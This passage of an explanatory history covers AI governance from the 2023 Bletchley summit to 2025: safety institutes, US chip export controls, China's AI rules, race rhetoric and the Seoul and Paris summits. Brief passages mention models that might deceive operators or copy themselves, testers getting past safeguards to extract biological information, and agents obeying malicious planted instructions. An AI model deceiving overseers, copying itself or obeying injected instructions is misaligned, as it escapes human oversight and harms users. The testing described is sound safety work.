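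None of this was law, and Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had agreed in good faith. The text does not set a minimum period for testing, define a failing result, or require a company to wait for the testers to finish. Clark had imagined a government that could set conditions by saying "only if", but the governments at Bletchley got evaluation without that power.

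The testers' access was also limited. Clifford's principle was that governments should test a model in the form the public would receive. For a chatbot, that meant testing through a chat window. If anyone could download the model, the testers needed the full model, and if customers could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, the testers had to try that too. Britain did not ask for the model weights, but it arranged "logging-free" access so that companies would not train later models on the testers' secret questions.

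That principle makes sense for ordinary customers but doesn't account for theft. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the government might never have tried that if the public could use the model only through a chat window.

To take part, the companies had to give staff time to the tests and trust officials with commercial secrets. Three laboratories had promised Britain access by the summer, and in November they were still negotiating the details in what Clifford called "very complex documents". The companies had not agreed to delay launches, which could have been a greater burden.

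### Two institutes

Sunak had announced on 26 October that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, according to Donelan's letter to the House of Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's was the first, and its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, went to a government department.

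The institute planned four kinds of test. The first would check whether models could help criminals and attackers, for example with biological weapons. The second would check how well the companies' safeguards held up against people trying to break them. The third would look for harms to society such as bias and manipulation. The fourth, on loss of control, would check whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. At the summit, the institute's researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class. Mian admitted that much of this early work had not been peer reviewed.

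British taxpayers provided the £100 million, which covered two financial years. The government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the need remained. It said this was more than any other country was spending on AI safety, but it was still very small compared with the industry's budgets. The £100 million was then worth about $120 million, a fifth of what Clifford estimated the cheapest of the next models would cost to train.

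Parliament had not given the institute any legal power over AI companies. The UK government said the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release models, and would not certify any system as "safe". Refusing to certify systems was scientifically sound, because testers who fail to find a dangerous ability may not have asked in the right way, and a certificate would have made the tests look more reliable than they were. But without legal power, testers who found something alarming could only tell ministers and the company, and rely on one of them to act.

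Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a research centre in Washington. The institute would be part of the Department of Commerce and build on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would produce guidelines, tools and benchmarks to help organisations identify and reduce AI risks, and share information with the British institute.

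Greg Clark, a former Conservative minister who chaired the parliamentary committee, pointed out that the American institute would also give regulators technical guidance on matters such as discrimination by algorithms. Mian said it was too early to know whether Britain's would do the same. The British institute had a narrower plan, but it had started earlier and already had money and staff.

The British institute soon began to use that head start. By its third progress report, about eight months after Hogarth took over the Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. Jack Clark of Anthropic later said he would once have expected such a government body to go "extraordinarily wrong". Instead, he said, it moved as fast as a start-up and ran large tests as soon as Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic had an interest in good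 relations with the institute, but Clark also had direct experience of its work.

### A report without recommendations

All the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments give governments with conflicting policies a common account of the evidence. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) said the writers would summarise existing research on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. Clifford said Britain had asked for people without large commercial interests, and that he expected mostly academics.

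The countries promised only to nominate experts, and Britain paid for the secretariat. The report would be non-binding and would make no policy recommendations. These limits probably helped countries agree, since a government could accept a finding about what models can do without accepting any particular law. They also meant that governments could ignore the report after welcoming it.

Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked whether a report that needed the agreement of 28 countries would already be out of date when it was published. Clifford answered that this was why the next summit, in South Korea, would be held after six months instead of a year. He expected companies to release their next models at about the same time, so the report might describe the science just before it changed.

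### The American executive order

The week's binding measure was an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety test results to the US government. NIST would write testing standards, and other agencies would address threats to infrastructure and the use of AI to design dangerous biological materials. The order also covered civil rights, privacy, workers, consumers and the government's own use of AI.

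The executive order's reporting rule was binding on the companies, unlike anything they had agreed to at Bletchley. It was not a heavy burden, because they already tested their models and now would also have to report the results. The rule entitled officials to information but did not let them stop a release, and like several of the July promises, it applied only to future models. The order was also less secure than a law, because the next president could revoke it.

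Some journalists wrote that Biden had upstaged Sunak. Martin preferred to think that the British summit had acted as a "forcing function", a deadline that made the United States finish its work. Biden had been working with AI companies since the spring, and an order covering so many subjects must have taken months to write. So the summit may have influenced the order's date but probably had little effect on most of its contents. British officials had talked to the White House weekly and then daily before the summit, which would have given them plenty of time to coordinate.

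The order caused trouble for Sunak at home because it made his own policy look thin. Greg Clark read out parts of the draft American guidance that accompanied it. The guidance would require federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days of its publication and to account for their use of AI in predicting crime, deciding asylum cases and screening tenants. Britain's nearest equivalent was a voluntary standard under which public bodies described the algorithms they used, and by Clark's count they had published six reports in more than a year. Mian replied that British regulators already had the powers they needed and that the data protection regulator, for example, was using them.

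### Judging the summit

Clifford said that in the summer he would have settled for putting AI safety on the international agenda, and that the results were near the upper end of what the organisers had hoped for. He had helped run the summit, so he was not neutral. But Gill, who had not helped run it, also thought the announcements were near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

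Martin thought it was unfair to compare Bletchley with a hypothetical better summit, because nobody else had offered to hold one. He argued that governments had failed to hold any such conversation while engineers were building the internet, and that people were still suffering cyberattacks and online crime as a result. Martin was a professor at the Oxford school where Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative, held a fellowship, but he called Sunak's decision to interview Musk in public after the summit "silly".

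Critics complained most about the lack of enforcement. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the signatories had not called for any specific regulation of AI. Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, wanted binding requirements for companies developing powerful models. He called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of dangers that could end their way of life and then said he would not rush to act. Shortly before the summit, Sunak had asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. That is a fair argument against detailed technical rules but a much weaker one against a simple duty to report tests, which Biden imposed that same week.

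Campaign groups also objected that they had too few places among the roughly 150 participants. Mian thought the press had exaggerated this. He pointed to the published list of civil society groups that attended and to earlier discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Those four are two learned academies, a research institute and a trade association, so consulting them does not address the campaigners' complaint. The first day did include a session on harms to society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, where participants warned that frontier AI already threatened democracy and civil rights.

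Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, made a deeper objection in *AI Safety* (2024). He feared that governments would call a system safe because its harm was invisible. For example, an algorithm might reject a job applicant for reasons that track her race or sex without having malfunctioned or been hacked, and she may never find out unless the employer has to explain the decision. He wanted openness about a system's code and data, its goals and its individual decisions, and found hardly any of this in the debate on AI safety.

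He overstated how narrow that debate was. The Declaration lists transparency, explainability and reducing bias among the things governments need to address, and the British institute intended to test for discrimination. But the new arrangements support his main point. They were meant to give governments access to models and test results, and the rejected applicant would gain nothing from them unless a government acted on her behalf.

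Martin had a different reason to worry about where governments directed their attention. Years earlier, he wrote, they had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while criminals used ordinary software flaws to steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that officials might repeat the mistake by concentrating on human extinction. The comparison is a useful warning about where to put effort, but the absence of a catastrophe in one technology is weak evidence about its likelihood in another. The institute's first plans covered both catastrophic and ordinary harms.

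Countries such as Nigeria and Brazil signed the Declaration but were not included in the session on testing. Clifford acknowledged that only a few companies, based in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the largest models, and that participants had repeatedly asked where this left poorer countries. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The programme might help people there use and adapt AI, but it would not give their governments a say in how long a company in California tested its next model.

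## National competition beside the talks, 2022 to 2024

When China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, the United States had been restricting China's supply of AI chips for more than a year. The restrictions began on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot cannot have caused them, but it did change what American officials thought the restrictions were for.

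### Chips before ChatGPT

Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. American controls had usually targeted particular buyers, such as blacklisted companies or foreign armed forces. The new controls on advanced AI chips covered all of China, a change that Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, called "a very big turning point" in an interview with The Wire China. The controls threatened to do a lot of damage because American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

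A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Data exchange matters because companies train a large model on thousands of chips at once, which have to keep sharing their results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The rules multiplied 312 by 16, which gives 4,992, just over the performance limit of 4,800. The A100 could also exchange 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit.

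The US government also wanted to stop China from making such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Suppliers needed a licence to send goods to Chinese factories that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or similarly advanced memory chips. Officials would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory, and would decide case by case if a multinational did. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories make chips. Some of the rules applied to goods that foreign companies made with American technology, which was essential because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

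In March 2023 the Netherlands and Japan announced their own equipment controls. Together with the United States, they accounted for nearly 90% of world sales of advanced chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, make faster military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022)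 noted that officials repeated the phrase when they briefed the public on the new rules. US officials were already pursuing a strategic lead, the advantage a country expects from having better AI than its rivals.

Jake Sullivan gave the speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022), a policy group chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Four days earlier, the group had published a report warning that America could lose a technology competition with China. Sullivan congratulated the group on the report and said that the government's new $52 billion programme for the chip industry was larger than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

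### What changed after the launch

Nvidia quickly designed a chip for the Chinese market, the A800, that it could sell without a licence. The A800 did calculations as fast as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, which kept it below one of the two limits. Chinese companies could still train large models on it, though less efficiently.

On 17 October 2023 the US government closed this gap by dropping the limit on data exchange. The new rules restricted chips based only on computing power, and exporters had to notify the government before selling some less powerful chips, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. The A800, which had the same score as the A100 (4,992), now needed a licence. The government also blacklisted 13 Chinese companies involved in AI chips, counting subsidiaries.

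Officials would probably have closed the gap even if ChatGPT had not been released. One told reporters that the update was "really focused" on loopholes, new technical developments and lessons from the first year. But Export Compliance Daily reported that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, now gave a different purpose, saying that limiting access to computing power would "significantly slow" China's development of the next generation of frontier AI. The government's main worry was still military. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rules cited the danger that frontier models would help China build better weapons.

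Sullivan has confirmed that the new models affected the policy. He often described it as a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that generative AI "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He said the basic aim was still to avoid supplying a rival with technology it could use to gain a military advantage.

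The United States tightened its export controls on computer chips fifteen days before the Bletchley summit. In *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023), TIME described this as a sharp escalation while the Biden administration was trying to cool tensions with China on other matters.

Some senior officials also became more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release: AGI might come soon, it might come suddenly, and the first country to build it might dominate the others for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the last idea the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, progress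 would speed up greatly once AI systems could do AI research themselves. The first country to reach this point would pull further ahead, and could use its AI to develop weapons that nobody else could defend against.

People who believe this care about small leads because faster research could widen them. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems take over the research and make it ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. This result depends heavily on the tenfold speedup. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers are short of chips and electricity, the leader may slow down and the rival may catch up.

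Sullivan was more cautious than the doctrine's strongest supporters. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had planned for the possibility of extremely powerful AI within a couple of years but did not think it was certain. Concern about AGI also predated ChatGPT. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces the 2022 controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had once studied threats to human survival at Oxford. ChatGPT's launch probably gave such people a larger audience, but the public record does not show how many officials it persuaded.

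Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked the defence secretary to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which requires American suppliers to fill the project's orders before lower-rated ones.

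All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects including Taiwan and unsafe toys, so it does not show how strongly each commissioner felt about AGI. The report defined AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people in every field and as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system could easily meet the first definition but not the second, and Congress would then not know whether the project had succeeded.

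The report also contained hardly any evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The introduction to its summary listed AI among the industries that Beijing subsidised, along with batteries, aviation and robotics, but did not mention any such attempt. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless said publicly that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. Congress did not fund the project that year.

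### How China responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so local companies had the market to themselves if they could build something comparable. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, admitted that this would be hard, comparing it to football, in which everyone can dribble and shoot but few can do it as well as Lionel Messi. The city of Beijing had already promised to support companies that tried to build a rival to ChatGPT. Baidu, Alibaba and dozens of other companies joined in, including the start-up Baichuan, whose founder had run the search engine Sogou. Chinese newspapers called the contest the "war of a hundred models".

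On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, said that China should attach importance to both developing general AI and preventing its risks. A month later Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the party's national security commission that called for better governance of AI.

China's rules for generative AI followed in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August. They applied to services for the public in mainland China but exempted research and tools that companies used only internally. Providers had to train their models on lawfully obtained data, label generated images and video, and remove illegal content. They also had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their chatbots from encouraging people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence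 public opinion, its provider had to register the algorithm and pass a security assessment.

Industry had won several concessions since the first draft in April. The Cyberspace Administration had originally wanted everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed. It had also given providers three months to retrain a model that produced banned content, and had threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final rules required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and left out the deadline and the specific fines. Chinese regulators evidently did not want to stop companies that were trying to catch up.

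Much of what China's chatbot rules required was political censorship, but the rules were binding and applied before a product reached the public. Chinese companies had been under these stricter rules for 17 months when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

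Whether Beijing was racing to build AGI is disputed, and the Politburo's statement can be read either way. Its term for general AI, 通用人工智能, is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but Transformer points out that it can also mean "general-purpose" AI, a tool with many uses, like electricity, and not necessarily a machine that outthinks everyone. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in testimony to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology and do not have AGI as their goal (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

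The best evidence for this view is Transformer's report that the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's scarce chips. A serious state project to build AGI would probably have to pool them. Official plans are weaker evidence, because a government may leave its real aims out of them. The plans that analysts cite most also date from 2025 and 2026, so they do not show conclusively what Xi and his colleagues wanted in 2023.

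Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have similar ambitions. These companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The American controls may explain part of this caution. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), they made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, and companies responded with models that needed less computing power. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips has little reason to rely entirely on ever larger models. China's restraint after 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with unlimited chips.

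### France defends Mistral

Countries other than the United States and China were competing too. In the spring of 2023 three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris, and in June they raised €105 million before they had a product. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, soon after France and Mistral had joined the testing session at Bletchley. The three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

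President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe should not regulate technology so heavily that it no longer invented or produced any. He worried less about China than about depending on American companies. Mistral also had good connections in Paris. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company, owned shares in it and spoke publicly against strict rules.

France won only part of what it wanted. In December the negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but they reserved the heaviest ones for models with "systemic risk" and gave open-source developers some exemptions. In February 2024, soon after France had accepted the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and had the computing power and customers that Mistral needed. The deal angered some members of the European Parliament, who had listened for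 months to arguments about European independence.

### How companies promoted the story of a race

Technology companies had been warning Washington about China since long before ChatGPT. In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied how and why the companies used these warnings. One of the four described the research in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying about Facebook's misuse of personal data, told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese companies.

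Defence contractors used similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company received a $249 million contract from the Department of Defense in 2022.

After ChatGPT's release, opponents of regulation argued that new rules would help China. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill on safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, citing competition with the country to support its requests on data centres, government purchases and copyright. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that Anthropic and Google also cited international competition in their submissions. The AI Now Institute found the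 same argument in debates over antitrust and privacy law.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the beliefs that politicians and other participants shared. In this view, American companies promote the country's values and interests simply by building AI, so restraining them seems unpatriotic.

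All this is good evidence that companies found the story useful, but it does not show that they persuaded the government. The 2022 chip controls are hard for the theory to explain. Nvidia lost sales because of them and later called export controls "misguided", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them tighter. Both said their preferred policy would help America win. Since companies on opposite sides used the same story, it cannot have determined the policy by itself. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that it would help China.

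Transformer is also less detached than outside academics. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also paid for research centres that helped shape Biden's policy. Transformer discloses this and criticises those centres anyway.

The researchers accept that some advocates sincerely believed in the danger. Sullivan is the clearest case, since he had no AI company to promote and gave specific reasons. While he was in office, the United States found Chinese malware in the systems that run its water, electricity and pipelines. China was also carrying out what he called probably the largest peacetime military build-up in history. According to CSIS, the Chinese military openly requested American AI chips in its procurement records.

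Two countries can be serious rivals without being in a race that either can win. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line because ideas spread too quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach was worth trying. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread much more slowly. Only a few countries have ever mastered stealth aircraft or the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

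That exception matters for the chip controls because the US government can keep a machine that weighs many tonnes and comes from a single Dutch company out of China, even though it cannot easily keep out a good idea. The controls may therefore preserve an advantage for years even if most of the rest of the argument against racing is right.

Arbel and Tokson also fear that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling. If each government treats the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, both will soon have evidence that they are racing. Rendall and colleagues add that such a race would endanger the winner too, because the winner might cut safety work and lose control of its own systems. Sullivan doubted that the controls were driving China towards war. He saw a "pretty deep tension" between that argument and the claim, often made by the same people, that the controls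 did not work.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Biden administration described its approach to China as competition with guard rails. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the aim was to "compete like hell" while talking enough to prevent a conflict. On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. The tighter US controls on chip exports to China took effect two days later.

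The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, whom Transformer names among the officials behind the chip controls, co-led the American delegation. A foreign ministry diplomat led the Chinese side. American officials had said beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation. In Geneva they complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, set no date for another meeting, and held no second round before Biden left office.

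The talks between the United States and China failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of AI separately from the competition over it, while China's main grievance was that competition. Each side also had reason to suspect that the other would use a discussion of dangerous abilities to learn how advanced its rival's models were.

China and the United States cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where they could support general principles without making concessions. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Neither resolution was binding. Scientists could be more specific than diplomats because they did not speak for their governments. Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red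 lines" for AI. One was that no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, as Amadori and colleagues record.

Biden and Xi reached one precise agreement. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to this in 2022, but China had not. Three days after the Lima meeting, the congressional commission published its call for a new Manhattan Project.

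The statement in Lima was easier to agree on than anything in Geneva because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither country had to give up any advantage in AI to keep the promise. The statement included no means of verification, and inspectors would find it hard to prove that software had no part in a launch decision. It also left out Russia, which inherited "dead hand", a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues warn that this kind of automation may appeal most to weaker nuclear powers, which have more reason to fear that an enemy could destroy their command before they could respond.

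## From safety to growth: the summits and institutes, May 2024 to February 2026

South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Companies made their most specific safety promises so far, and governments agreed to link their new AI safety institutes. The joint declaration from the fourth summit, which ended in New Delhi in February 2026, no longer contained the word "safety". The British and American institutes had also dropped the word from their names by then, but they were still testing models.

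### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, two South Korean companies and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

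Each framework was meant to work as a set of if-then rules. The company would first set thresholds, or levels of risk it considered intolerable. One threshold might be a model giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company would then test how close its models came to each threshold and add safeguards to keep the risk below it. If no safeguard was good enough, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

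The White House commitments of 2023 had been mainly about tests and reports. The Seoul promise was the first joint promise that could require a company to abandon a model while its rivals carried on. But each company would choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and judge its own safeguards. It could also change its approach, as long as it explained why in public.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley.

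Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on thresholds of their own and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They said a model could pose severe risks by helping people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. Their statement, which appears in full in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was more precise about these dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. China signed neither this statement nor the leaders' declaration.

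Ten countries and the EU also agreed to form a network of safety institutes. The UK government said the institutes would share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor harm caused by AI. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the American election. Its members tried out a joint test on one of Meta's Llama models, partly to learn how much differences in method affected the results. By then the British and American institutes were also testing models together before release, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

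In September 2024, the summits and institutes looked like the beginning of a system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate the institutes' work, and serious testing to start with the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

### Revocation and R1 on the same day

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours. Companies no longer had to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which called for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI.

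Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to reason at greater length and to correct its own mistakes, with much less human feedback than OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Anyone could download R1 for free.

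The low reported training cost alarmed American investors. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so a competitor starting from nothing would have to spend more. Nevertheless, on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

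R1 made the argument for speed more persuasive. If China was only months behind, American politicians could say that the country had no time for safety rules. But R1 cannot have caused the revocation of Biden's order, because the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to revoke it.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, draws the opposite conclusion in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he argues that a country that gives up safety rules to gain a few months will soon lose the lead and still lack the rules. Benchmark scores are only part of a lead, because a country with more chips can also serve more customers and run more experiments. But Abiri's argument applies well to the revoked order, since companies that already ran safety tests probably saved little time by not reporting them.

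### Paris

The French had chosen the name AI Action Summit by May 2024, when it appeared in the Seoul Declaration. That was eight months before Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1. The French summit's programme covered subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture.

Some of the people closest to the process were uneasy about this before the summit began. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo whose 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio, warned that political attention might wane and the focus of the summits might drift. It recommended that the countries and companies with the most advanced AI negotiate about its dangers in one track, and that a much larger group discuss its benefits in another.

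The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and then talked about opportunity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator.

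Supporters of light regulation were delighted with the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach. Vance said he was not dismissing every safety concern, but he proposed no way to deal with any of them.

About 60 countries and organisations, this time including China, signed the final statement. Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all signed at Bletchley, did not. The American delegation reportedly disliked the language on inclusion and international institutions. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

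*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley. That was a reasonable guess in February 2025, but it looks weaker now because a year later Britain endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that offered even less on safety.

### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, said the institute's work would not change, but also that it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. At Bletchley, its researchers had demonstrated class bias in a model. The renamed institute put criminal misuse and national security first, and set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the production of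 child abuse images.

The institute grew after the change. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Its budget rose to about £66 million a year, from an average of £50 million under the original two-year grant. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its first Frontier AI Trends Report described the results. Its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was getting harder. Experts needed 10 minutes to get forbidden biological information from one model, and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. That is some evidence that outside testing, or the developers' own work, was making certain products safer.

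The American institute's director left in February 2025, and on 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never been able to limit anyone. It was much smaller than its British counterpart. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

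Its testers still worked with American companies. They examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, as did the British institute. Both also looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The American testers found two weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of the user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Testing had largely developed as Belfield expected, but the political system he expected around it had not.

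The American centre also began assessing a rival country's models, a task that would have been out of place at Bletchley. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones. Software agents running on the most secure of the DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely than the American agents to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. This is a useful warning for anyone thinking of using the models. But the centre had chosen its subject deliberately, and the result was also convenient for a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

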